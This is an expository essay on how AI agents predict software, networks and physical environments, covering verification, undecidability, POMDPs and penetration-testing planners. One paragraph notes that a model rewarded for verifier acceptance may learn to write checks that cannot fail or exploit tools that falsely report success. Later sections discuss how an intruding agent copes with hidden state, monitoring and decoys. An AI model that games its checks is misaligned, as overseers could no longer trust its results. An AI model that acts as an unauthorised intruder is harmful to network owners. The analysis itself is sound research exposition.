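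These arguments are stronger when software is compared with bridges than when it is compared with kitchens. Parnas was comparing software with engineered devices kept within their normal range, and he noted that some physical systems switch abruptly between states. For example, if a robot's grip on a wet plate weakens slightly past some threshold, the plate falls. A robot's world model therefore has to handle sudden changes too, usually without a written account of where they occur.

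All three also wrote mainly about building software that can be trusted, which is harder than predicting what one program will do next. An agent can often read the program, copy it, add instructions that record each step, and run it again. The exactness that makes a single bit so dangerous helps here, because a program will normally do the same thing again if it has the same starting state, inputs and timing. A physical event, such as dropping a plate, can't be repeated that exactly.

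Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test the verified systems by duplicating packets, interrupting disk writes and returning false errors from the operating system. Together with other checks aimed at the specifications and verification tools, these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The stack overflow was one of the three they missed. The researchers designed the tools after finding the bugs, so this result is not an estimate of how many unknown bugs the tools would catch.

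Testing also has limits that better tools cannot remove. Dijkstra remarked that tests can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, and by Rice's theorem no general procedure can answer every question about what programs will do. Copying a program for testing also doesn't reproduce the system it runs in. AWS already tested EC2 at large scale before the outage, and afterwards it announced additional tests for the lease recovery that had failed. To recreate that night exactly, it would have had to reproduce its customers' traffic and the delays between its own machines.

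Parnas argued that software became reliable only through changes made in the field. He described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to change software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. One of his main objections to the missile defense system was that nobody could test it realistically before a war or repair it during one. His argument supports the idea that trials can replace much of a world model in software, though not for the missile defense system.

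### Weird machines

An attacker may be interested in the behavior that a specification leaves out. Security researchers call one kind of this behavior a weird machine. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien tried to precisely define ideas that people who break software had used for years but rarely written down.

A general-purpose computer can be in an enormous number of states, and a program restricts it to a small fraction of them. For example, a ticket machine's program might store 1 while it waits for money, 2 once the customer has paid and 3 while it prints. The memory holding that number could also hold a 7. If a flaw lets some strange input put a 7 there, the designer's description no longer covers what happens next. The computer may keep following the program's instructions, even though they were not written for that state. An attacker who can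 steer it with more inputs is in effect programming a second, unintended machine.

Security therefore depends on what the computer actually does, even where that differs from the manual. Predicting the second machine can take a very exact model, which may hold for only one version of the program. But the model can be narrow, and someone with a copy of the program can correct it by running tests. Building it rarely requires knowing how objects move. Some weird machines, however, arise from hardware behavior that the programmer's model leaves out, and physical knowledge could help predict those.

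Proofs can rule out some of these possibilities. If their assumptions hold, the seL4 proofs imply that the kernel has no buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. They would not stop an intruder with a stolen password, because a system that accepts a valid password is following its specification. The intruder never has to put the system into a state its designers did not intend.

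### Proofs written by AI

Brooks wrote in 1986 that verification took so much work that only a few substantial programs had been verified. Language models can now write programs together with proofs that a computer can check, and the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. If verification comes to take little work, much more software could come with a dependable description of part of its behavior. An agent could then rely on written rules more often.

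Brooks pointed out that even perfect verification shows only that a program meets its specification. Someone still has to decide what to prove, and he thought arriving at a complete and consistent specification was the hardest part of the job. Specification may become a larger share of the work as AI takes over the proofs.

Letting a language model write both the program and its specification would weaken one of verification's main protections. According to Fonseca and colleagues, a verified component can violate a proved property only if the program contains an error and a second error, in the specification or verifier, happens to conceal it. If different people write the program and the specification, they are less likely to make matching mistakes. A model that misunderstands a request could make the same mistake in both, and the proof would still succeed.

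People have also written checks that cannot fail. One example program for Chapar was supposed to confirm that a photo was available once the post announcing it had appeared, but it looked for the post again instead, so the check always succeeded. A model rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its work might learn to write checks like this, or to exploit a tool that reports success after a crash. Fonseca and colleagues noted that bugs in verification tools matter more when the programmer is an adversary.

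They also built a tool that can catch some weak specifications. It disables parts of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not require whatever the missing part did. In tests on three IronFleet functions, the tool averaged 18, 377, and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to rediscover the missing rule about duplicate requests. Because verification is slow, this could take a long time for a large program, and someone still has to decide whether the specification should require the behavior that disappeared.

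## Undecidability and the limits of prediction

An agent could know a program's source code, starting state and inputs completely and still have no general way to work out what the program will eventually do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they call it undecidable because no such algorithm exists.

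### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone has written a checker that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input. A programmer could then use the checker inside a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the checker reports that the program would stop, and stops if the checker reports that it would run forever.

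Suppose the programmer gives Contrary its own text as input. If the checker reports that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever, and if it reports that Contrary will loop forever, Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost every question about what programs do. It covers any property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) lists some of the questions the theorem makes undecidable, such as whether a program uses memory safely and whether two programs are equivalent.

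No tool can always tell whether a program will ever delete a company's payroll file, because such a tool could be used to solve the halting problem. For any program, we can write a second one that simulates it in isolation and deletes the payroll file when the simulation ends. The second program deletes the file if and only if the first one halts, so the tool would be able to tell whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

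Rice's theorem allows a tool that sometimes answers "unknown". It also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", or about what the program does within a fixed number of steps. For example, running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

### Whether an access right can leak

The undecidability result closest to computer networks is about permissions. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) described permissions with an access matrix, which has a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files and lets Joe run one and read the other.

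| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Subjects count as objects, so the full matrix also has columns for Sam and Joe. To change the matrix, a command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For instance, the command that lets Joe read Data checks that Sam owns it.

A right leaks when a command puts it into a matrix cell that did not contain it. Owners want to share some rights, so an administrator would first remove the trusted users from the matrix, then ask whether any sequence of commands, however long, could give the right to somebody new.

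Harrison and colleagues showed that no algorithm can answer this question for every system, because permissions can imitate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. In their construction, each square is a subject, and the subject's right to itself represents the symbol on the square. The subject at the machine's current position has a second right to itself, which represents the machine's state. Each subject also owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.

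Each rule of the Turing machine becomes a command. Suppose that when the machine is in state *q* and reads symbol *X*, it writes *Y*, moves left and enters state *p*. The matching command checks that a subject has the rights *q* and *X*, deletes both, then gives *Y* to that subject and *p* to its left-hand neighbor. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the final state appears only if the machine halts, so a general test for leaks would solve the halting problem.

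The construction depends on commands that can create new subjects without limit. Without such commands, the question is decidable, but the general procedure probably takes exponential time. The question is also decidable when each command makes only one change. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the 1976 analysis of this case had wrongly ignored commands that delete rights. Deleting a right from a cell can matter because the right can later leak back into that cell. They corrected the proof, and the main result still stands. But single-change systems are too limited to be realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

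Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* states that the question is undecidable in general even when rights can be added but never deleted. Other restrictions work much better. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, mentions a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, whose security can be checked in time proportional to its size. A designer can therefore avoid undecidability by choosing suitable rules.

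The result is a bigger problem for defenders than for intruders, who need only one route. Listing the commands that leak a right is enough to show that it can leak, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every possible sequence of commands. Harrison and colleagues noted that in single-change systems, every leak has a fairly short demonstration, though it may be hard to find. There is probably no such guarantee of a short proof that a system is safe.

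### A small program that runs for a long time

Even a small program can be hard to predict. The busy beaver problem is to find the most steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder in 1989. The following table shows its entire program.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
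|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | Write 1, move right, go to D | Write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | Halt | Write 0, move left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A. In its first four steps it writes four 1s and turns back. On the sixth step it erases one of them and enters state E for the first time. It would halt if it read a 0 there, but it reads the 1 it wrote on its first step. It halts after 47,176,870 steps.

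For decades nobody knew whether another five-state machine could run longer than the record holder and still halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that none can, which required determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. A program that detects loops and early halts settled nearly 97% of them. Other automatic methods settled almost all the rest, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of the 13 eventually loops, but only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop just by running the machine.

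No algorithm can calculate, for every number of states, the record for the most steps a machine can take before halting. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because a machine that runs even one step past the record for its number of states will never halt. The six-state record is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a machine found in June 2025 that halts after so many steps that, as Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reported, it is physically impossible to write out the numbers in standard notation.

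### Computational irreducibility

Anyone can find out what the five-state machine does by following all 47 million steps. Some systems can be predicted much more quickly. For example, a formula can give the position of an idealized planet in a thousand years without tracing every orbit in between. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems have no such shortcut, even when their rules are simple and fully known. He calls these systems computationally irreducible, and writes that predicting one takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

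Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, rows of colored cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Some soon settle into a repeating pattern. Wolfram says only that one of the others "appears to be" irreducible. That caution is necessary because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, shows that a complicated process can have a shortcut. From time to time its tape holds a row of *a* ones, then a zero, then *b* ones. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for jumping from one of these moments to the next. If *b* is even, *a* goes up by 2 and *b* becomes 3*b*/2 + 2. If *b* is odd and *a* is above zero, *a* goes down by 1 and *b* becomes (3*b* + 3)/2. If *b* is odd and *a* is zero, the machine halts. The first five jumps are as follows.

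| *a* | *b* | Machine steps until the next jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 47 |
| 2 | 8 | 111 |
| 4 | 14 | 250 |
| 6 | 23 | 500 |
| 5 | 36 | 1,209 |

These five jumps replace 2,117 steps, and each jump covers roughly twice as many steps as the one before. About 30 jumps cover more than a trillion steps. Antihydra is therefore far from irreducible, yet nobody knows whether it ever halts. Being able to skip steps does not necessarily settle a question about a program's whole future, such as whether it will halt.

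Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system that finds such rules automatically. It uses Google's Gemini language model to propose rules from recordings of a machine's tape, without analyzing the machine's own rule table, and then proves them in the proof checker Lean. By October 2026 it had found and proved exact rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis before. It is still unknown whether these machines halt. In effect, the system learned a faster transition function for a small digital environment by observing it.

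Irreducibility also matters less when a prediction need not be exact. In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible cellular automata become predictable when their cells are grouped into blocks and only the large-scale pattern is tracked. One of these automata can perform any computation a Turing machine can. LeCun's approach to the falling pen relies on the same idea, and both methods fail if the task depends on the detail they leave out.

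### The same limits in physics

These limits do not separate software from the physical world, because physical systems are subject to them too. Wolfram (1985) pointed out in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that computers are themselves physical systems. Much simpler physical systems can also compute, at least in theory. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional force field can behave like a Turing machine. Almost any question about its long-term motion is undecidable, even if its starting position and velocity are known exactly. In 2021 Robert Cardona and colleagues constructed a steady flow of an ideal fluid, one without viscosity, that can also imitate any Turing machine. No algorithm can always tell whether a particle drifting in it will reach a given region. Their flow exists in a specially constructed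 curved space, so the result does not directly apply to everyday fluids such as water.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can tell, for every model of a material, whether it has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a quantum system's lowest state and the next one up, and it determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. They designed a grid of interacting particles that has a gap if a given Turing machine halts and has none if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

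The question is strictly about an infinitely large grid. Finite samples can also be misleading, because one of these materials may seem to have no gap at every size tested and then suddenly acquire one at a larger size. No algorithm can calculate that size in general. Cubitt and colleagues called their models highly artificial and did not know whether the result would survive small changes to them. In July 2026, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia showed in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that an arbitrarily small disturbance of a particular kind makes the gap question decidable for a later, one-dimensional version. It is unclear whether the same is true in two dimensions.

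Undecidability can occur in both software and physical systems, but it comes up much more naturally in software. Physicists had to construct special systems to produce it, whereas computers are built to run arbitrary programs, and a downloaded file may contain one. In this respect, the physical world is easier to predict.

Moore's particle is unpredictable even to someone who knows its starting state exactly. Chaos limits prediction differently, because nobody knows the starting state exactly and small errors in it grow exponentially. If an error doubles every second, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about 10 seconds.

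Software is easier to predict in this respect, because an agent can copy a program's state exactly, which leaves no initial error to grow. The advantage is smaller for a live service, whose traffic and delays are hard to copy.

### Finite computers and typical programs

Real computers have limited memory, which in principle removes undecidability. A program with fixed memory and no outside input has a finite number of possible states, so if it does not halt, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. But one kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which gives 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. No computer could go through them all. Harrison and colleagues said much the same about access rights, where the question becomes decidable if the number of files is limited but can still be hard to answer.

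A stronger reply is that undecidability is about all possible programs, and the programs people write may be much easier to predict. Sultan and colleagues tested whether language models could tell which of 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition always stop, as about two thirds of them do. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had an F1 score of 0.98 on programs that stop and 0.97 on programs that can run forever. F1 scores reflect both false alarms and missed cases, and have a maximum of 1. The competition deducts up to 32 points for a wrong answer and gives at most 2 for a right one. Under those rules, and with an answer counted only when ten attempts agreed, GPT-5 would have come second, behind a specialized tool called PROTON.

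The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly identified a program that could run forever, it gave a valid description of the endless path only 41% of the time. All the models scored lower on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads (parts that run at the same time). Network services often run many threads, so the high overall scores may not carry over to them.

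Meta's team for *CWM*, its code world model, designed a test of predicting whether programs stop. The team expected the task to be difficult because it is undecidable, which is an easy mistake to make given the theorem. Sultan and colleagues describe the results on that test as strong.

An agent can also run the program. If the program stops soon, the agent has its answer, but otherwise it learns only that the program has not stopped yet. This approach would fail on the machine that takes more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps to reach its loop, though few ordinary programs behave like that.

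Many questions about networks are easier still, because the rules are finite and fairly simple. Whether a packet can get from one machine to another depends largely on a few fields in its header, which routers and firewalls compare with lists of rules. With the older, still common IPv4 addresses, the two addresses, two port numbers and the protocol come to 104 bits. A checking program can avoid trying all 2<sup>104</sup> combinations by starting with all possible packets as one group and splitting the group only where a rule treats some packets differently. The packets left at the destination are the ones that can get through.

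Cloud companies, including Amazon, offer customers automatic checks of this kind, which analyze the network's configuration without sending any traffic. As with proofs about verified systems, the results are reliable only if their assumptions are correct, and the checks do not cover flaws in the firewall's own software.

### Good guesses and guarantees

For most purposes an agent only needs to be right often enough, and none of these theorems prevents that. Antihydra is an extreme example of a machine that allows a confident guess without a proof. Its count *a* rises by 2 when *b* is even and falls by 1 when *b* is odd. If odd and even numbers turn up at random and about equally often, *a* keeps growing and never gets back to zero, where the machine could halt. On that assumption, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it ever halts at less than one in 10<sup>224,000,000</sup>. An agent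 would therefore bet that Antihydra runs forever. The agent could still be wrong, because the numbers are not random, and poor models of this kind have predicted that machines would halt when mathematicians had proved they would not.

The undecidability theorems rule out a world model that can answer every question about every program. This limit applies to every algorithm, whatever world model it contains. The theorems are not evidence that language models predict software badly, and they do not show that software requires less world modeling than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

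A checker's average accuracy matters less when an adversary chooses the programs it must judge. Just as Contrary defeats one particular checker, an attacker can write a malicious program that a known scanner misjudges, even if the scanner is right about nearly all ordinary software. Defenders can respond by allowing only programs and permissions simple enough to check. An intruding agent does not need such certainty. If failed attempts have few consequences for it, a guess that is right one time in ten may be enough.

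## Hidden state in networks and in physical environments

Undecidability limits even an agent that knows a program completely. An agent inside a computer network also sees very little of the network. A command typically shows it only the part of one machine that its account has permission to view, at the moment the command runs. The table gives examples of what stays hidden.

| Hidden from the agent | How it can matter |
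|---|---|
| Hosts behind filters | A database answers the web server but ignores the agent's machine, so it looks like an unused address |
| Permissions | The agent can see a file's name but finds out whether it may change the file only by trying |
| Trust relations | A backup server accepts logins from a partner company's system |
| Scheduled jobs | A program that runs at 2 a.m. undoes the change the agent made in the afternoon |
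| Monitoring | Two failed logins look the same to the agent, but only one of them raises an alarm |
| Other users' actions | An administrator moves a service to another host between two of the agent's commands |

Some of these facts may be hidden from the network's owners too. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that cloud services from different providers often rely on each other's authorization. This can create routes to higher privileges that are visible only when the system is viewed as a whole.

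The number of possible states in a network is less of an obstacle to an agent than being unable to check some facts or trust some of the answers it gets. If five yes-or-no facts matter about each of 20 hosts, the network has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer listing a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years, but an agent could identify the true state from 100 correct answers, one for each fact.

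### Updating a belief after an unreliable answer

The POMDP gives an exact rule for using answers that may be wrong. In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, it has six parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states | Every combination of facts about the hosts |
| *A* | The actions | Query a host, log in, change a setting |
| *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | The probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′ | A query usually leaves the state as it was |
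| *R*(*s*, *a*) | The expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s* | The value of success, minus time and risk |
| Ω | The possible observations | The replies, including silence |
| *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) | The probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′ | How often a query misses a service that exists |

If the agent's belief state is *b*, it gives each state *s* the probability *b*(*s*). After taking action *a* and observing *o*, its new probability for state *s*′ is:

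*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × [Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *b*(*s*)] ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

This formula generalizes the calculation the agent made in the row of four cells. The sum in brackets is the probability of arriving in *s*′, and the division rescales the results. In that example, *O* was always 0 or 1 because the goal never looked like an ordinary cell. When an observation can mislead, *O* lies between 0 and 1.

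Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a host runs a certain service. It sends a probe, a short message meant to get a reply. Probes miss an existing service 20% of the time and falsely detect an absent one 5% of the time. The probe does not change the host, so the sum in brackets is the old probability.

If the probe detects nothing, either the service exists and the probe missed it (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), or the service is absent and there was nothing to detect (0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665). The probability that the service exists falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.665), or about 0.083. If a second probe also detects nothing, it falls to about 0.019.

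The second step assumes that the errors are independent, as they might be if a busy network loses messages at random. Suppose instead that both kinds of error have lasting causes, such as a filter that drops every probe to one in five of the hosts that run the service. A second probe then gives the same result as the first, and the probability stays at 0.083. After five unanswered probes, an agent that wrongly treats them as independent will believe the chance is about 1 in 5,600, when it is still 1 in 12.

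The agent can avoid this mistake by treating the filter as part of the hidden state. It could then try a different kind of query, or send the query from a machine on the other side of the filter. But the agent can't learn from the belief-update formula that it has left something out. The update depends on a model of how observations arise, and an agent with a bad model can become very confident of something false.

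### Penetration testing as planning under uncertainty

Programs that plan penetration tests had to deal with hidden state long before language models, and early ones mostly assumed there was none. In a common kind of attack graph, each attack is listed with its requirements and what the intruder gains from it. For example, an attack might require that the intruder controls the web server and that the database host runs an outdated program, and it would give the intruder control of the database host. The planner then calculates how far an intruder could get by combining attacks.

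*Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) sets out the assumptions behind a similar planner that the security company Core Security had used commercially since 2010. It was assumed that the planner had a map of the network and a list of the software on every machine, that the intruder's actions didn't change the network or the software, and that an intruder who gained control of a machine never lost it. Under these assumptions, finding the best attack on a single target was the same problem as finding the shortest route on a road map.

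Even the owner of a network rarely knows its exact configuration, because individual users install and update their own programs. Core Security's tool therefore scanned the network extensively before planning, then treated the most plausible configuration as the true one. The scans took time, generated a lot of traffic, and still left some uncertainty.

*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013; first presented at a workshop in 2011) made the scans part of the plan. A state in the model consists of each machine's configuration and whether the tester controls it. The tester can scan, attack or give up. The configuration determines the result of each action, so all the uncertainty is in the initial belief.

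In one example, a machine has eight equally likely configurations. A scan that narrows down the operating system leaves four, each with a probability of one quarter. If an attack that works on only one of the eight fails, seven remain, each with a probability of one seventh. A failed attack therefore provides information, just as a scan does.

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013), a 2012 conference paper by the same researchers, gives a fuller example. The tester has two attacks, and both fail if the machine has a certain memory protection enabled. Success adds 100 to the tester's score, and every action subtracts 10. After a scan, the second attack has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. If the tester has already tried the first attack and failed, the protection is probably on. The second attack then has only about a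 5% chance of working and an expected value of −5, so it is better to give up.

A planner that assumes full knowledge cannot reason like this, and neither can one that gives each attack a fixed chance of success. Hoffmann points out that the second kind of planner can treat each attempt as independent and repeat the attack until it works. With a 30% chance per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But if the attack failed because the machine doesn't have the flaw, it will fail all ten times. Treating the attempts as independent is the same error as counting five dropped probes as five separate pieces of evidence.

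The POMDP model scaled poorly. In the simplest tests in the workshop paper, each additional machine tripled the number of states. With eight machines, there were 6,562 states, and the solver ran out of memory while reading the problem. In the 2012 paper, Sarraute and colleagues instead solved a separate POMDP for each machine and combined the results along routes through the network. This took less than 37 seconds for about 100 machines and 100 attacks, on a computer with 3 GB of memory.

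They compared the shortcut with solving the whole problem at once, which they could do for up to six machines. The shortcut's plans were worth 1.96% less on average and 14.1% less in the worst case. The average loss increased with the number of machines and was 4.37% at six, so it could be considerably larger at 100. It remained unclear whether the method was more cost-effective than Core Security's existing planner.

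The model was also much simpler than a real intrusion. The tester started with a correct map of the network. In the workshop paper, Sarraute and colleagues also assumed that a tester who controls a machine can see its whole configuration. They left out administrators who respond to an attack, and said that including them would turn the problem into a game.

The initial belief was also hard to obtain. Sarraute and colleagues started from the results of the previous test and estimated how likely each program was to receive an update on any given day. Uncertainty grew with the time since that test, then shrank because most programs had probably reached their latest version. Real intruders don't have the previous test's results, and Hoffmann called the question of where to get the initial belief "still wide open". *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (2021)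 returned to a fully observed model because POMDPs needed many such probabilities and nobody had shown that they worked on large networks.

Language models can act without writing these probabilities down. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that they cope with uncertainty implicitly. An agent keeps a text description of the network and can ignore parts that no longer apply, for instance after a failed attack locks an account. A rule-based planner would need explicit instructions to discard them. This may explain why language models can be useful in networks that POMDP solvers can't handle. But they may still ignore the wrong parts, or fail to detect that several silent probes have the same cause.

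### How hard the planning problem is

An agent that sees the whole state can find the best plan fairly easily. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) give the planning time as proportional to *K*<sup>4</sup> in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, where the numbers of states, actions and steps are each at most *K*. If *K* is 100, that is on the order of 100 million operations.

An agent that sees only part of the state may need to consider its whole history. With ten possible actions and five possible replies, there are 50 combinations at each step and about 10<sup>34</sup> possible histories after 20 steps. A belief state summarizes the history without losing anything useful, but infinitely many belief states are possible. A planner can restrict itself to a grid of them, though the number of grid points it needs can grow exponentially with the number of underlying states.

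*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that this difficulty is probably unavoidable. Over a finite horizon, the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. Even with unlimited computing beforehand, an agent probably could not carry out the best policy efficiently in every case. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is NP-complete and so probably somewhat easier, because a plan is then a fixed list of actions.

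*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites a proof that, over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always tell whether some policy's expected reward reaches an exact threshold, even if later rewards count for less. An agent can still get as close to the best reward as it likes. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) explains that discounting makes the distant future matter so little that a long enough finite plan is nearly optimal.

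Other undecidable questions concern goals that an agent must achieve with probability 1, which may involve behavior that continues forever. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives exact algorithms for two classes of POMDP in which the agent almost surely learns the full state eventually. In the penetration testing models of Sarraute and colleagues, repeating an action on the same target brings nothing new, so every sensible plan ends and the infinite case does not arise.

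Planning is also easier when observations are informative. Golowich and colleagues proved that approximate planning then takes only quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The result holds no matter how complicated the transition function is. One of their examples of informative observations is a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise.

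Dobson and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough. Whatever the true state is, a single observation must let the agent guess it correctly with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is one half, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten guesses is right. The agent does not know which guess is right, but it can keep track of the possibilities.

Networks fit this condition poorly. The theorem is about noisy views of the whole state, whereas an agent in a network often gets an accurate view of a small part of it. In the network of 20 hosts, a reply that revealed all five facts about one host would leave 95 facts unknown. If every combination of those 95 facts is possible, no method of guessing the full state from that reply could guarantee a success rate above 2<sup>−95</sup>.

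These theorems describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. The method for 100 machines worked because the researchers could treat the machines largely separately and most facts stayed the same. General-purpose solvers have also improved. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, recalls that most test problems once had fewer than 30 states and still took hours. The first big advance handled 870 states in about 50 hours by considering only a sample of the beliefs the agent might come to hold. But 870 states is still a tiny fraction of 2<sup>100</sup>, so agents in large networks have to simplify the problem.

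### What a robot cannot see

Robots also face hidden state in their environments. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) gives the example of asking a robot to gently open a cupboard halfway. A picture does not show how far the door can travel, how strongly a spring or friction will resist, or whether a catch is holding it shut. Kurniawati describes a robot that has to pick up an oil container without knowing how full it is. If the container is nearly empty, it may fall over when the robot grips it from the side.

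Hidden state in physical environments has rough counterparts in networks. An agent's position determines whether it can see a cup behind a box or a host behind a filter. Objects that look the same can respond differently because their mass or friction differs, as can software because its version or settings differ. A pedestrian's intentions are hidden in much the same way as an administrator's.

Robots also act to gather information, as an attacker does when scanning a network before an attack. Lauri and colleagues mention a robot that uses its first few pushes to find an object's center of mass, and a self-driving car that slows down to see what pedestrians will do. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that slightly turns an object during a handover to see how the person responds.

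It is easier to keep track of things out of view in the physical world, because objects persist and move continuously. If a robot last saw a ball three seconds ago and the ball cannot move faster than one meter per second, the ball is within three meters of where the robot saw it. Most objects also affect only what is near them, so a robot loading a dishwasher can usually ignore what is happening in the next room.

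Files also persist, often for years without wear. But changes can spread farther and faster in a network than in the physical world. If an administrator disables an account in a central directory, the account can stop working almost at once on hundreds of machines, including ones in other countries. In the AWS outage, an empty directory entry stopped customers from making new connections to a database that had not moved. An agent's access can also grow suddenly. In the model of Sarraute and colleagues, taking control of one machine immediately makes all its neighbors reachable.

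This difference is not absolute. A plate can break in an instant, and a power cut affects a whole neighborhood. Networks also have something like distance, since filters between subnets limit how a change on one host affects others. But a robot can work out physical limits from a general knowledge of physics, whereas a network's limits depend on how somebody set it up. A language model may know how filters usually work and still have to find out what a particular filter allows.

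Networks are often much easier to measure than physical environments, because an agent with the right permissions can look up exact versions and settings. To estimate an object's mass, a robot usually has to touch or lift it. *PhysCaP* (2026) found that models working from vision alone could not reliably infer such properties, so its robot measures mass and stiffness by handling the object. Measuring an object this way can also change its state, as when a push that reveals its center of mass also moves it.

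In the 2012 tests by Sarraute and colleagues, simple scans carried a penalty of 10 points, and the two valuable machines were worth 9,000 and 5,000. The researchers based these figures on Core Security's practical experience. With penalties this small relative to the rewards, an agent can check many facts that it could never have predicted without losing much of its score. It still has to know which facts to check and when an earlier answer may be out of date.

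Agents can easily get exact answers about a network mainly when they have permission to query its machines. An administrator's agent repairing a service can query most of the machines involved. An intruder in the same network sees only what its current account may see, and its queries may attract attention or reach a decoy that returns false answers, so far more of the network's state can be hidden from it. Even the administrator's agent can't query what another user is about to do, so it has to predict it, much as a self-driving car has to predict what a pedestrian will do.

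## Fast feedback as a substitute for prediction

An agent doesn't have to guess a server's memory limit if it can look it up, and a wrong guess matters less if it can undo the failed command. Rodney Brooks made a similar case for robots in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that "the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough."

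One of Brooks's robots, Allen, avoided obstacles without a map. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from its source, with nearer objects pushing harder, and moved in the direction of the combined push. Another layer of the program made Allen wander by adding a new random heading about every ten seconds. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, followed moving objects using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Most of these robots ran on a clock that ticked 25 times a second. Allen did not need to predict that someone would step into its path, because the next echo would show it. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) reports that such robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

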